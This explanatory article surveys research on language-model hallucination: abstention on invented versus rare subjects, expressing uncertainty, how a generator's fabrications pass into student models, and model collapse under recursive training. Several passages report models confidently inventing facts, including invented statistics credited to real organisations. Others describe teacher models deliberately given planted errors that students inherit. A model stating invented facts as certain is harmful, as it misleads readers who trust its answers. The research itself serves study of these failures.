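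*HalluHard* suggests that obscure subjects fall into a "dangerous middle zone" because an obscure real title leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves no consistent trace. This explanation fits Claude's mistake about Karpathy, but the experiment recorded only the models' answers, not their internal workings. When reasoning before answering, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often, especially on niche questions, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

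Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built a much larger test of 62,411 nonexistent terms and names. They recombined parts of real ones, producing phrases such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a public corpus of over 2.3 trillion tokens. They tested 21 models and counted every response that didn't abstain as a hallucination.

Models were more likely to treat invented subjects as real when the question assumed they existed. Six widely used open models did so 16.2% of the time when asked whether the subjects existed, but 33.4% when asked what they meant. The gap was even wider for GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting, which failed to abstain on 4% of questions about whether an invented term existed and 73% of questions about a place connected with one, such as where it was discovered. The model could evidently often identify a term as invented, yet it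 answered anyway when the question assumed the term was real.

Jung and Gonen also compared invented subjects with real ones. They called a subject rare if it appeared at most 15 times in the corpus and common if it appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented subjects correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare ones and at 0.322 with abstention on common ones. They conclude that invented subjects can stand in for rare ones in studies of how models behave.

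This is compatible with *HalluHard*, because a correlation doesn't show that two rates are equal. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of questions about invented subjects, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of those about rare ones. The two rates are perfectly correlated, yet every model abstains 30 percentage points less often on the rare subjects. Models that are cautious about invented subjects tend to be cautious about rare ones too, but models in general can still be more willing to answer about the rare ones.

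The measurements inside the Bielik models are compatible with both results. Activity that separated famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly was much worse at separating obscure from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. The lowest figure, for the smallest model, is about the same as the best result Brzezinka got from shuffled labels in a similar comparison. The larger models seem to represent obscure names much like invented ones, but not identically.

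Asking models about invented subjects is useful for comparing how cautious they are, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often a model fabricates facts about real niche subjects. If models answer more readily about real subjects, the test will overstate how often they abstain on them. Some of those extra answers will also be correct, whereas any description of an invented term as real is false.

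An abstention can contain false statements too. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 responses that declined to answer about an invented subject and found that 23 of them made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of the 64 stated something false or mentioned something that does not exist. When a model declines to define a term and offers a similar one instead, the similar term is still worth checking.

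### The cost of abstaining, and the case for expressing doubt

A high abstention rate isn't good in itself, because the models that abstained most often in the test of invented subjects also tended to abstain more often on real ones. How many correct answers a model withholds by abstaining depends on how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Yona and colleagues distinguish this ability, which they call discrimination, from calibration. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 60%, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

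In one simulation, a well-calibrated model starts with an error rate of 25%, and its confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers, or about 390 of the 750 it would get right on 1,000 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Published AUROCs for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. A stricter confidence target would make such a model abstain more often, but it wouldn't make the model better at choosing when to abstain.

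Yona and colleagues therefore propose that models express degrees of uncertainty instead of answering flatly or refusing. A model should state an answer plainly if it would give the same one every time, and say it is unsure if it would often give a different one. They call this faithful uncertainty because the wording reflects how confident the model is in the answer, whether or not the answer is true. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Refusing to answer would lose the 60 correct answers, while hedging would keep them and warn the reader that any of the 100 could be wrong.

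DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so a faithful response would have said that it was unsure or didn't know. Brzezinka found that this kind of disagreement helps predict errors even in models that never hedge. Across questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the variation among five answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Much of that probably reflects the easy distinction between famous people and everyone else, and asking five times takes about five times as much compute.

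One objection is that users like decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark a single date or line of code as uncertain. In a biography of Ingrid Moe, a note that her birthplace is uncertain would show an editor where to start checking. Others argue that models already contain a hidden signal of whether a statement is true, and that researchers only need better ways to read it. If they are right, models could abstain while withholding far fewer correct answers, but Yona and colleagues doubt that one such signal covers the whole range of rare facts.

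Training a model to express doubt faithfully is also difficult. The right amount of doubt depends on what the model knows, which changes during training while the examples stay fixed. An example that says "I don't know" about a fact the model has already learned teaches it to express false doubt. A model might also learn to hedge whenever it sees a rare name, regardless of its confidence in the answer. Current models have much room to improve, since most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues examined contained no hedge.

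Even perfectly faithful hedging would miss some errors. For example, a model that has learned a misprinted birthday well will repeat it with full confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", and reducing them requires better knowledge.

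## How a model's fabrications pass into the models trained on its text

A false birthday in one conversation reaches one reader. If a developer puts the same sentence into a generated corpus, every student that trains on the corpus may learn it. The argument that students inherit fabrications in this way has four premises:

1. A generator fabricates most often about rare subjects.
2. Its text doesn't mark which claims are false.
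3. It can repeat a false claim more often than human text states the true one.
4. The student's loss has no term for truth.

If all four hold, a student will tend to repeat the generator's false answers about rare subjects. The argument applies mainly to text the generator writes from parametric knowledge, because source documents can supply facts it might otherwise make up.

### How often generated text is wrong

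Models know less about a fact when fewer documents state it, but most of them answer anyway. A request for an encyclopaedia article assumes that there is something to write, and Jung and Gonen found that such assumptions make models more likely to fabricate. This could affect even a strong generator that knows far more than the models in older experiments and is able to decline unfamiliar subjects. Developers also have the most reason to generate text on subjects where human text is scarce.

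Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, measured errors in a large generated corpus. They trained a model with 3 billion weights to read one document and write a related one, with no instruction to keep the facts. From a forum post that complained about the espresso at a San Diego café, it wrote an article that called the café's baristas amazing. Another model then judged 10,000 documents from each source:

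| Source | Factual error | No factual error | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web documents | 1.81% | 66.74% | 31.44% |
| Generator with 10 billion tokens of real text | 15.09% | 50.47% | 34.43% |
| Generator with 50 billion tokens of real text | 8.65% | 59.43% | 31.91% |

Among the documents that the judge could assess, the error rates were about 3%, 23% and 13%. More real text made the generator more accurate, and a leading model would probably do much better than either version. But these rates leave out many of the errors that matter most for niche knowledge, because the judge put a document in the last column if it was mainly opinion or if it concerned personal, obscure or unverifiable subjects. A fabricated biography of Ingrid Moe would probably have been put there.

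*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, a 2025 paper, reports a much smaller audit of 40 sampled answers that Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, had written to train an adviser model. Of these, 11 contained a clear factual error, or 16 if less certain errors count. Typical errors were invented minimum scores and statistics credited to real organisations. Because the audit covered only 40 answers and used one model as judge, the true rate could be well above or below these figures.

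Text with this many errors can still be useful for training. At the smaller scale, Yang and colleagues' student averaged 50.0% on six question-answering tests when the generated documents were added, compared with 47.7% when the real documents were repeated instead. Its score on TriviaQA rose from 22.5% to 25.9%. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on unfiltered text that the model had written without a prompt. Its scores in reasoning, mathematics and code improved, but a Llama model gained much less from the same treatment.

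These gains suggest that a generated corpus can be useful despite its errors, but they provide little evidence about whether models trained on it inherit those errors. Neither group tested its student models on the particular false claims in the generated text. Average scores can also rise while a model loses detail. In a further experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, models kept or improved their test scores while their ability to reproduce training passages word for word fell by more than 95%.

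### What saved text leaves out

Most wrong answers contain no hedge, such as "probably born in Oslo", that would teach the student model some of the generator's uncertainty. A developer who saves only the text also loses the probability the generator gave each word. A generator that gives Oslo a probability of 40% and one that gives it 99% can both write "Ingrid Moe was born in Oslo".

The student might still learn to rely less on the corpus as a whole. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models learned from a special token which biographies to memorize, and a developer could put a similar token on generated documents, but it would mark every claim in a document alike. If the passage about Moe gives the right employer and the wrong birthplace, the token can't help the student learn which one is wrong.

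Contradictions between passages are more informative than any one passage alone. If a generator gives Moe a different birthday each time, the contradictions show that it hadn't learned the date, even though each passage states its date without hedging. What the student model learns then depends on how closely the false dates agree.

### One true date and fifty generated passages

Suppose one human document gives Moe's birthday correctly, and a generator writes 50 passages about her, each with a date. In 30 of them it gives the same wrong date, and in the other 20 it gives scattered ones. A student that matches the frequencies in these 51 texts has the probabilities

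$$P(\text{shared wrong date})=\frac{30}{51}\approx 59\%,\qquad P(\text{true date})=\frac{1}{51}\approx 2\%$$

The scattered dates make up the remaining 39%. The student will output the shared wrong date 30 times as often as the true one under random sampling, and every time under greedy decoding.

If all 50 dates are scattered across the year, no false date dominates. The student is still wrong about 98% of the time, but its answers vary when someone repeats the question, which is a warning sign. Greedy decoding removes that sign because the student always gives the most frequent date. Among 50 random dates, there is a 97% chance that at least two coincide. The true date usually appears only once, so the most frequent date is usually a false one that happened to appear twice. The student gives this date every time, even though it assigns it a probability of only about 4%.

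Greedy decoding does more damage when the generator uses it. Suppose the generator gives 1 January a probability of 2% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364 dates. Under random sampling, about one passage in 50 contains 1 January. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability rises to 13%, or six or seven passages in 50. Under greedy decoding, all 50 contain it, and the student gives 98% to a date that had a probability of only 2% in the generator. Varied prompts might make the passages differ, because a different wording can make a different date the most probable. Writing all the passages in one session would make them more likely to agree, because the first date would stay in the context and influence the later ones.

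Developers usually remove duplicate documents, but most of the fifty passages would survive because they are worded differently. The variety may even help the student learn the error, because models learn a fact better from several wordings than from one. Only one sentence gives the true date, and a model may not learn a fact from a single sentence at all, so the 2% estimate for the true date is probably too high.

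Repetition can also help. If 25 of the 50 passages gave the right date and the rest gave scattered wrong ones, the true date would have a probability of 26/51, or 51%, and greedy decoding would always produce it. Training on generated text strengthens whichever answer the generator produces most often. For well-documented facts, that answer is usually correct, which helps explain how a corpus with many errors can raise a student's average score.

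### Whether truth has an advantage in training

The example assumes that a student matches frequencies. One objection is that true statements fit together better than false ones, so a model that learns patterns may favour the truth even though its loss has no term for it. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have written. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution exactly 50%.

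When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solutions 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for them on this measure. With four random errors for each correct solution, the larger model gave the correct ones 36%, compared with the 20% that frequency matching predicts, so correct solutions had a real but modest advantage.

In the main tests where the errors followed one consistent false rule, the model showed no preference for correct solutions. It chose them in 48.8% of pairs, and most of the shortfall from 50% is explained by the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Its preference then depended largely on how often each kind of solution appeared in training. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Krestnikov also changed Wikipedia paragraphs consistently,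 for example by replacing every "France" with "Japan". The models preferred the original paragraph only 46–49% of the time, no better than chance.

The advantage against random errors probably doesn't extend to birthdays. The correct solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so a model that has learned some arithmetic has some basis for favoring it. Ingrid Moe's birthday can't be inferred from her name. Frequency matching looks like a reasonable assumption for arbitrary facts, at least those that appear often enough for the student to learn them.

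The results with consistent errors are more worrying, because a generator's guesses often follow patterns. A model that knows little about obscure Norwegians may place most of them in Oslo. In another of Krestnikov's tests, the wrong answer depended on one visible digit of the problem, so models could learn to predict it. The correct share fell to 43–45% in models with 418 million to 3 billion weights. Krestnikov couldn't establish whether the models had moved towards the false answers or only become less sure of the true ones. If students do learn such rules, a generated corpus could lead them to place even Norwegians it never mentions in Oslo.

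### Errors that reappeared in students

Kalai and colleagues showed that a model can fabricate even after training on error-free text, so a student model's wrong answer doesn't prove that it inherited the error. To detect inheritance, researchers need either an error the student would almost never make by itself or a comparison model trained without the generator's text.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, planted errors in teacher models to study distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The task was to score eight items and return the scores as a list. They fine-tuned the teachers to end the list one item early in 19–22% of their answers. The students initially made this mistake in at most one of 808 samples, but after they trained on text written by the teachers, their rates rose by 19 to 23 percentage points across six pairs of models. A second planted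 error, a repeated item number, also passed to the students at close to the teacher's rate.

Frequency matching predicts this result, which is easy to miss. With Qwen3 models, the early ending didn't appear under greedy decoding because the correct continuation was still the most likely one. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking students on randomly sampled answers as well. But these were errors of form that could occur in any answer, so a student had many chances to learn them. A false birthday occurs only in passages about one person, and the experiment doesn't show how many such passages a student needs to learn it.

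Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared student models trained on a larger model's translations with models of the same size trained on the original human translations. The students got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often, although this figure varied widely and there was no increase for Polish to English. They also gave the same translation to five or more different sentences 14% more often. One student had picked up a website's name from the larger model's translation of a phrase about the Dominican Republic's electrical industry, and added it even when the phrase it had to translate didn't include it.

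Students don't copy everything, however. Dankers and Raunak found that they rarely reproduced translations in which the teacher had little confidence, and that they often produced better ones. *The Oracle and The Prism*, a 2025 paper on explaining film recommendations, describes a student that left out some of its teacher's false statements, including a supposed link between *Back to the Future* and *The Wizard of Oz*, but it supports this only with selected examples. The translation result is stronger evidence, but a student can replace an odd translation with a more regular one because it has learned how the two languages correspond. It has no similar way to correct an isolated fact, such as an obscure person's birthday.

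Mistakes in labels can affect students too. Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024), in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, studied models that read a text and list the facts in it. Developers can create training data for this task by having a generator write a text to match a list of facts. If the generator adds a fact of its own, the list leaves it out. Rogulsky and colleagues imitated this by deleting 28% of the facts from the lists. Their model's recall, the share of facts it found, fell from 93.0% to 73.9%. It fell by about as much when they kept the lists intact and added unrelated text whose facts weren't listed, so having fewer labels was probably not the cause.

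For whole documents, recall fell from 68.8% to 29.6%, although the two training sets may have differed in other ways. Adding kinds of facts that the model didn't have to list had very little effect. The students learned to omit facts rather than invent them, and an added fact could be true, so the result is about labels that don't match the text. It shows that a student can learn a general habit, as well as individual errors, from flawed examples.

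### Learning to answer without knowing

Generated text can also teach a student model to give a specific answer when asked about an unfamiliar name. Unlike a learned false claim, this habit can affect answers about people the corpus never mentions, and it can develop even if every answer in the corpus is true.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model from 2023. They first asked it questions about facts in Wikidata, using ten prompts for each question. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones. If the model never gave the right answer, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets that mixed known and unknown facts in different proportions, always with correct answers.

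The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned all of them, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

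Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown facts. A model that has learned a training set of only known facts should score about 44%, and one that has learned only unknown facts about 29%. In the test with only unknown facts, measured accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts the base model had reliably known, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

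Gekhman and colleagues treat these wrong answers as hallucinations because the model was answering from memory. The training answers were true, so the model hadn't copied its errors from them. A large generator could therefore cause a student model to hallucinate even by writing accurately, if it writes about facts the student doesn't know, at least in long fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show that the same happens in pretraining, where models acquire most of their facts.

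*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that when a model can't work out the answer to a training question, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like, and that it later answers unfamiliar questions with the same kind of blind guess.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the labelled answers were half B and half C for unfamiliar questions, and spread evenly over all four letters for familiar ones. As test questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards half B and half C. When the labelled answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly instead, the model's guesses became even too.

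A second experiment trained models on trivia questions with three kinds of answers. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more false answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions instead abstained more often as familiarity fell. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions, and its abstentions didn't depend on familiarity. A developer therefore can't prevent fabrication by adding refusals to a corpus at random. The refusals have to be on questions the student can't answer, and the generator has no direct access to that information.

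Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When it also lost 3 points for abstaining, it guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining had no penalty, answering raised the expected score only if the model was more than 60% confident, and it increasingly abstained. They also trained models to grade answers. If every unfamiliar example in the training set was a correct answer, the grader tended to approve unfamiliar answers whether or not they were true. Such a grader could pass false labels on to other models.

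Later work is consistent with this but measures the habit less directly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2025 follow-up, cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that student models answered correctly before distillation and incorrectly afterwards. One of three recurring failures was confident invention, which occurred most often on factual questions. The paper attributes it to overconfidence that the teacher acquired from reward training. The categories came from reading examples and using a model to find similar ones, so they don't show how often a student inherits the overconfidence.

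Some developers now plan for this problem. In SYNTH, a generated corpus based on Wikipedia, a fifth of the examples were meant to be refusals, corrections or hedges, because a corpus in which every question has a confident answer "teaches the model to always answer" (*It's All Training*, 2026). Correcting Ingrid Moe's birthday in all 50 passages would stop the student model from learning the false date, but the student could still invent a birthday for another obscure geologist.

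### Training on probabilities instead of text

A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can give the student more than the finished text. Suppose the teacher gives Oslo a probability of 0.4 as Moe's birthplace, and Bergen and Trondheim 0.3 each. A saved passage contains only one of them, perhaps Oslo. For that passage, the student's loss is lowest if it gives Oslo a probability of 1. Researchers call this a hard label. With soft labels, the student instead learns from all three probabilities:

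$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_v q(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two match, so the student also ends up at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

With enough randomly sampled passages, hard labels would give the same result as soft labels. About 40% of the passages would name Oslo, 30% Bergen and 30% Trondheim, so their average loss would approach the formula above. Soft labels provide these probabilities in a single passage, which matters most for rare subjects with few passages. If the generator used greedy decoding, every passage would name Oslo, and hard labels would not reveal the other two cities however many passages there were.

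Soft labels preserve the teacher's uncertainty but don't correct its errors. If the teacher has learned a misprint with 95% confidence, the student will learn it with 95% confidence. If Moe was born in Bergen, the student in the example will still give the wrong birthplace 70% of the time when it samples an answer. But its probabilities still reflect the uncertainty, so later training could teach it to hedge or abstain.

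The measured gains are small so far. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with and without soft labels and checked whether the models' summaries of news articles were faithful to the source. For Llama 2, the strongest setting raised one measure of consistency from 86.3% to 87.7% on one set of articles and from 73.8% to 76.2% on another. A second measure of faithfulness fell on both sets. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs, and the tests didn't cover facts recalled from memory. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) also warns that distillation itself introduces distortions that can make a student's uncertainty differ from its teacher's.

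The teacher can also grade text the student writes, token by token. Li and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with their planted errors. The first pushes the student towards the teacher's choice at each point, much as soft labels do. It raised the rate of early endings by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. The second adjusts each token roughly in proportion to the probability the student already gives it. Because the students almost never ended the list early at first, this method raised the rate by less than 0.05 points in the same number of steps.

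In some runs, that protection only delayed the error. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen3 student for 210 steps instead of the original 42, three of eight runs picked up the error. Students that already made it in as few as 0.11% of their samples picked it up within 42 steps. A student that guesses birthdays evenly already gives each wrong date a probability of 0.27%. If factual errors spread in the same way, which the experiment didn't test, this method would offer little protection against a teacher's false date.

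## What repeated training on generated text does to rare facts

A student can later generate training text for another model, whose output may train a third. Over several such rounds, rare facts can disappear as well as become distorted. A generated corpus is a finite sample of what its generator could produce, and if the sample happens to miss a fact, the next model can't learn it. Researchers call this loss of rare content and variety "model collapse."

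Collapse can lead to new fabrications by removing true statements, whereas inheritance, described in the last section, adds false ones. If a generator writes nothing about Ingrid Moe, the next model learns no birthday for her, true or false, and may well make one up when someone asks.

### How resampling loses facts

Suppose a corpus contains N statements, and only one of them gives Moe's birthday. A model learns the corpus perfectly and writes a new one of the same size, drawing each statement at random from the old one. Each draw misses her birthday with probability 1 − 1/N, so the new corpus omits it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 1/e, or 37%, for a large corpus.

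If the new corpus does include the birthday, it may do so more than once, and each copy can then survive or die out separately. Let q_t be the chance that a fact with one statement has vanished after t rounds. Then

$$q_{t+1} = e^{\,q_t-1}, \qquad q_0 = 0$$

A fact stated once has a 37% chance of being lost after one round, 53% after two and 73% after five. A fact stated ten times is lost only if the copies of all ten statements disappear, which has a probability of 0.73^10, or about 4%, after five rounds. After ten rounds, the chance of loss is 84% for a fact stated once and 18% for a fact stated ten times.

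The calculation assumes that each model learns every statement it sees, even those it sees only once, and reproduces its exact frequency. Real models do worse on rare facts, and a low temperature makes rare statements even rarer. But the calculation also assumes that nobody adds human text and that the generator chooses its own subjects. A developer who requests an article on every name in a catalogue would keep Moe in the corpus, although the article on Moe might be wrong.

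In the idealised Zipf corpus described earlier, a million facts share about 14 million mentions. Five rounds of resampling would remove about 52% of the facts, but those facts account for only about 6% of the original mentions. Accuracy on questions drawn in proportion to mentions would therefore fall by about six percentage points.

### The experiments of 2024

The best-known demonstration comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model starts to lose rare content, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text cut into blocks of 64 tokens. They then had the model write a 64-token continuation of each block and trained the next model on these continuations.

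One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a church that it dated to both the 18th century and the late 19th, so it was already fabricating before any collapse. By the ninth round, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A model with a perplexity of 28 is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing evenly among 28 tokens. When they kept none of the original text, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The starting level is unclear, because the article also gives a perplexity of 34 for the model trained on real text. When they included a new random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

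Most rare facts can be missing even when the average loss is small. Suppose a tenth of each corpus in the resampling example is a new random sample of the original and the rest is generated. In the long run, about two-thirds of the facts stated once in the original would be missing from any given corpus, although some would return in later samples.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out why more generated text can't make up for such losses. They assume that the i-th most common fact appears with a probability proportional to i^−β, where β is greater than 1. A generator trained on T₀ samples has then seen facts only down to a rank k of roughly T₀^(1/β). With a million samples and a β of 1.5, k is about 10,000, ignoring constant factors. A student trained on T samples of the generator's text has an error of roughly

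$$E \approx T^{-(1-1/\beta)} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

The first term shrinks as the student gets more text, but the second does not, because the generator never writes about facts beyond rank k. After n rounds, the second term is n times as large. The model in this theory gives no answer when it hasn't seen the fact, so its errors are all lost knowledge.

Dohmatob and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages. They gave each model the first 96 tokens of a passage, had it generate the last 32, and trained the next model on those generated tokens. Extra training text became less useful with every generation, but mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage.

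Their theory predicts that a student given such a mixture will stop improving for a while, then start again once it has enough real text. In the example above, a student with 2% real text would need about 50 million samples to reach that point. One million of those would be real, the same number the generator started with, so the other 49 million would not have helped with the rarest facts. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar pattern and reports it in an image classification task. Both theories assume that generated text contains nothing beyond rank k, which makes real text the only source for those facts.

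In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers rarely throw away their old data. They trained models with 9 to 125 million weights on short children's stories and had each model write a new set of the same size. The loss on held-out stories rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new stories to all the earlier ones. The larger amount of data didn't explain the difference, because models still got worse when they trained on an equally large set of only generated stories.

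They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a linear rule to noisy data. If A is the error of the first model, the error after n rounds is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = A\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = A\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}A$$

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times as large if each round's data replaces the previous data, but only about 1.6 times as large if the data accumulates. The i-th round supplies only 1/i of the accumulated data and adds error in proportion to the square of that fraction, so the total error stays bounded however many rounds are run.

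### Whether a stable average protects rare facts

Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing from round to round. A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still lose rare facts, such as those about Ingrid Moe. The children's stories they used are fiction at a kindergarten reading level, so they provide little evidence about factual recall. In another experiment, with pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved major features such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate smaller details such as glasses.

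*A Tale of Tails* concludes from its theory that adding real text is "worthless" if the text covers only facts far rarer than those the generator lost, because the average error hardly improves. This conclusion depends on using average error as the measure, since the student would still learn those very rare facts, which might be exactly what a specialist needs.

Different definitions also explain much of the apparent conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, a model has collapsed if adding more data eventually stops improving it because a fixed share of the data is generated. In the simplest case, the error can't fall below p²c², where p is the generated share and c² measures how far the generated data departs from the truth. Even 1% generated data creates this floor, though it is only 0.0001c², compared with 0.25c² when half the data is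 generated. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error can remain bounded over many rounds, but it may still never fall to the level that real data alone would allow.

The speed of collapse also depends on how collapse is defined. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that, under pure resampling, the expected time until only one item remains is proportional to the size of the dataset. For the Zipf corpus above, that would be tens of millions of rounds. The paper reasonably concludes that total collapse is not a present threat, but it treats the loss of rare content as a separate question. The same corpus loses more than half its facts after five rounds.

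Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured rare content directly. One experiment used simple models that predict each word from the previous two. Le trained the first model on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then ran 12 more generations. Each generation's corpus was the same size, unless it kept all the earlier corpora. Le counted words outside the 1,000 most common as rare.

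| Content of each new corpus | Rare words, compared with the first corpus | Perplexity on human text, compared with the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier corpora kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

The last two rows have the same perplexity, but only one kept all the rare words. When the corpus was all generated or partly fresh, resampling arithmetic like that above predicted the share of rare words to within three percentage points, without being fitted to the results. This supports using the arithmetic for simple models that copy word frequencies.

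The 100% figure describes the corpus, which contains the original text by design, not what a model learned from it. If a developer keeps every earlier corpus in the resampling example, the corpus is six times as large after five rounds, and there is a 10% chance that it still states Moe's birthday only once, in the original text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that other rare facts can crowd out a fact even when the model sees it just as often, so a model might fail to learn a date that its corpus still contains. The larger corpus also includes every fabrication from earlier rounds.

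To test a more realistic model, Le repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m on its own output. After ten generations, the generated corpus still had 59% of the rare words, compared with the 33% that resampling predicts. Each generation started from Meta's original weights, which already encoded many of these words from pretraining, so the model could produce them again. *SIGMA* (2026) likewise found only a mild decline over 50 generations when every model restarted from the same base.

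Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each a home city to test facts that the original weights couldn't supply. Half of them appeared only about once in each full corpus of human text. Models trained entirely on such text named the right city for 55% of the people. When 70% of the text came from the previous model, accuracy was 19% if each generation restarted from Meta's weights and 65% if each continued from the previous generation's weights, because the models could accumulate facts across generations.

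Continuing from old weights did not protect rare content in general, though. In Le's test on recent research abstracts, also with 30% fresh text, restarted models had a higher loss than models trained only on human text, by 0.48 per rare word and 0.21 per common word. Continuing from the previous weights raised the gap for rare words to 0.83. It also preserved more outdated facts. When Le gave each invented person a 40% chance of moving between generations, continued models named an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for restarted models.

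Ordinary monitoring can miss the early losses. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that models' predictions became less varied well before standard validation scores got worse. Counting examples of a rare category may also miss losses within it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) studied models that generate pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A generated corpus could keep the same number of articles on Norwegian geologists while losing most of what made them informative.

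Filtering generated text for quality may make the problem worse. In Le's experiment with OPT-125m, keeping the half of the samples with the highest likelihood under the model left only 5% of the rare words after ten generations, while keeping a random half left 57%. Favouring rare words did not solve this in the simpler models, because it also kept the errors around them. A useful filter would have to distinguish rare facts from rare mistakes, which likelihood alone can't do.

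### Machine translation in small-language Wikipedias

Every remedy that worked in these experiments needed human text, and the supply of new human text may shrink if people rely on language models. Le illustrates this with a theoretical model where people either find out a fact at a cost or ask an AI for free. If finding out costs 30% of the value of a correct answer, people switch between the two until the AI is right 70% of the time, which leaves them no better off than they were without it. This result assumes that everyone faces the same cost, and nobody has tested it with real users.

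*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that collapse may affect small languages earlier and more severely because they make up a small part of the training data. Wikipedia is often one of the largest collections of text in a language with few writers, so errors there can strongly affect what models learn.

In September 2025, MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* described how machine translation had filled some of these editions. Volunteers working in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text.

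When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, he first deleted almost everything. People who did not speak Greenlandic had published nearly all of its articles. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, later closed the edition.

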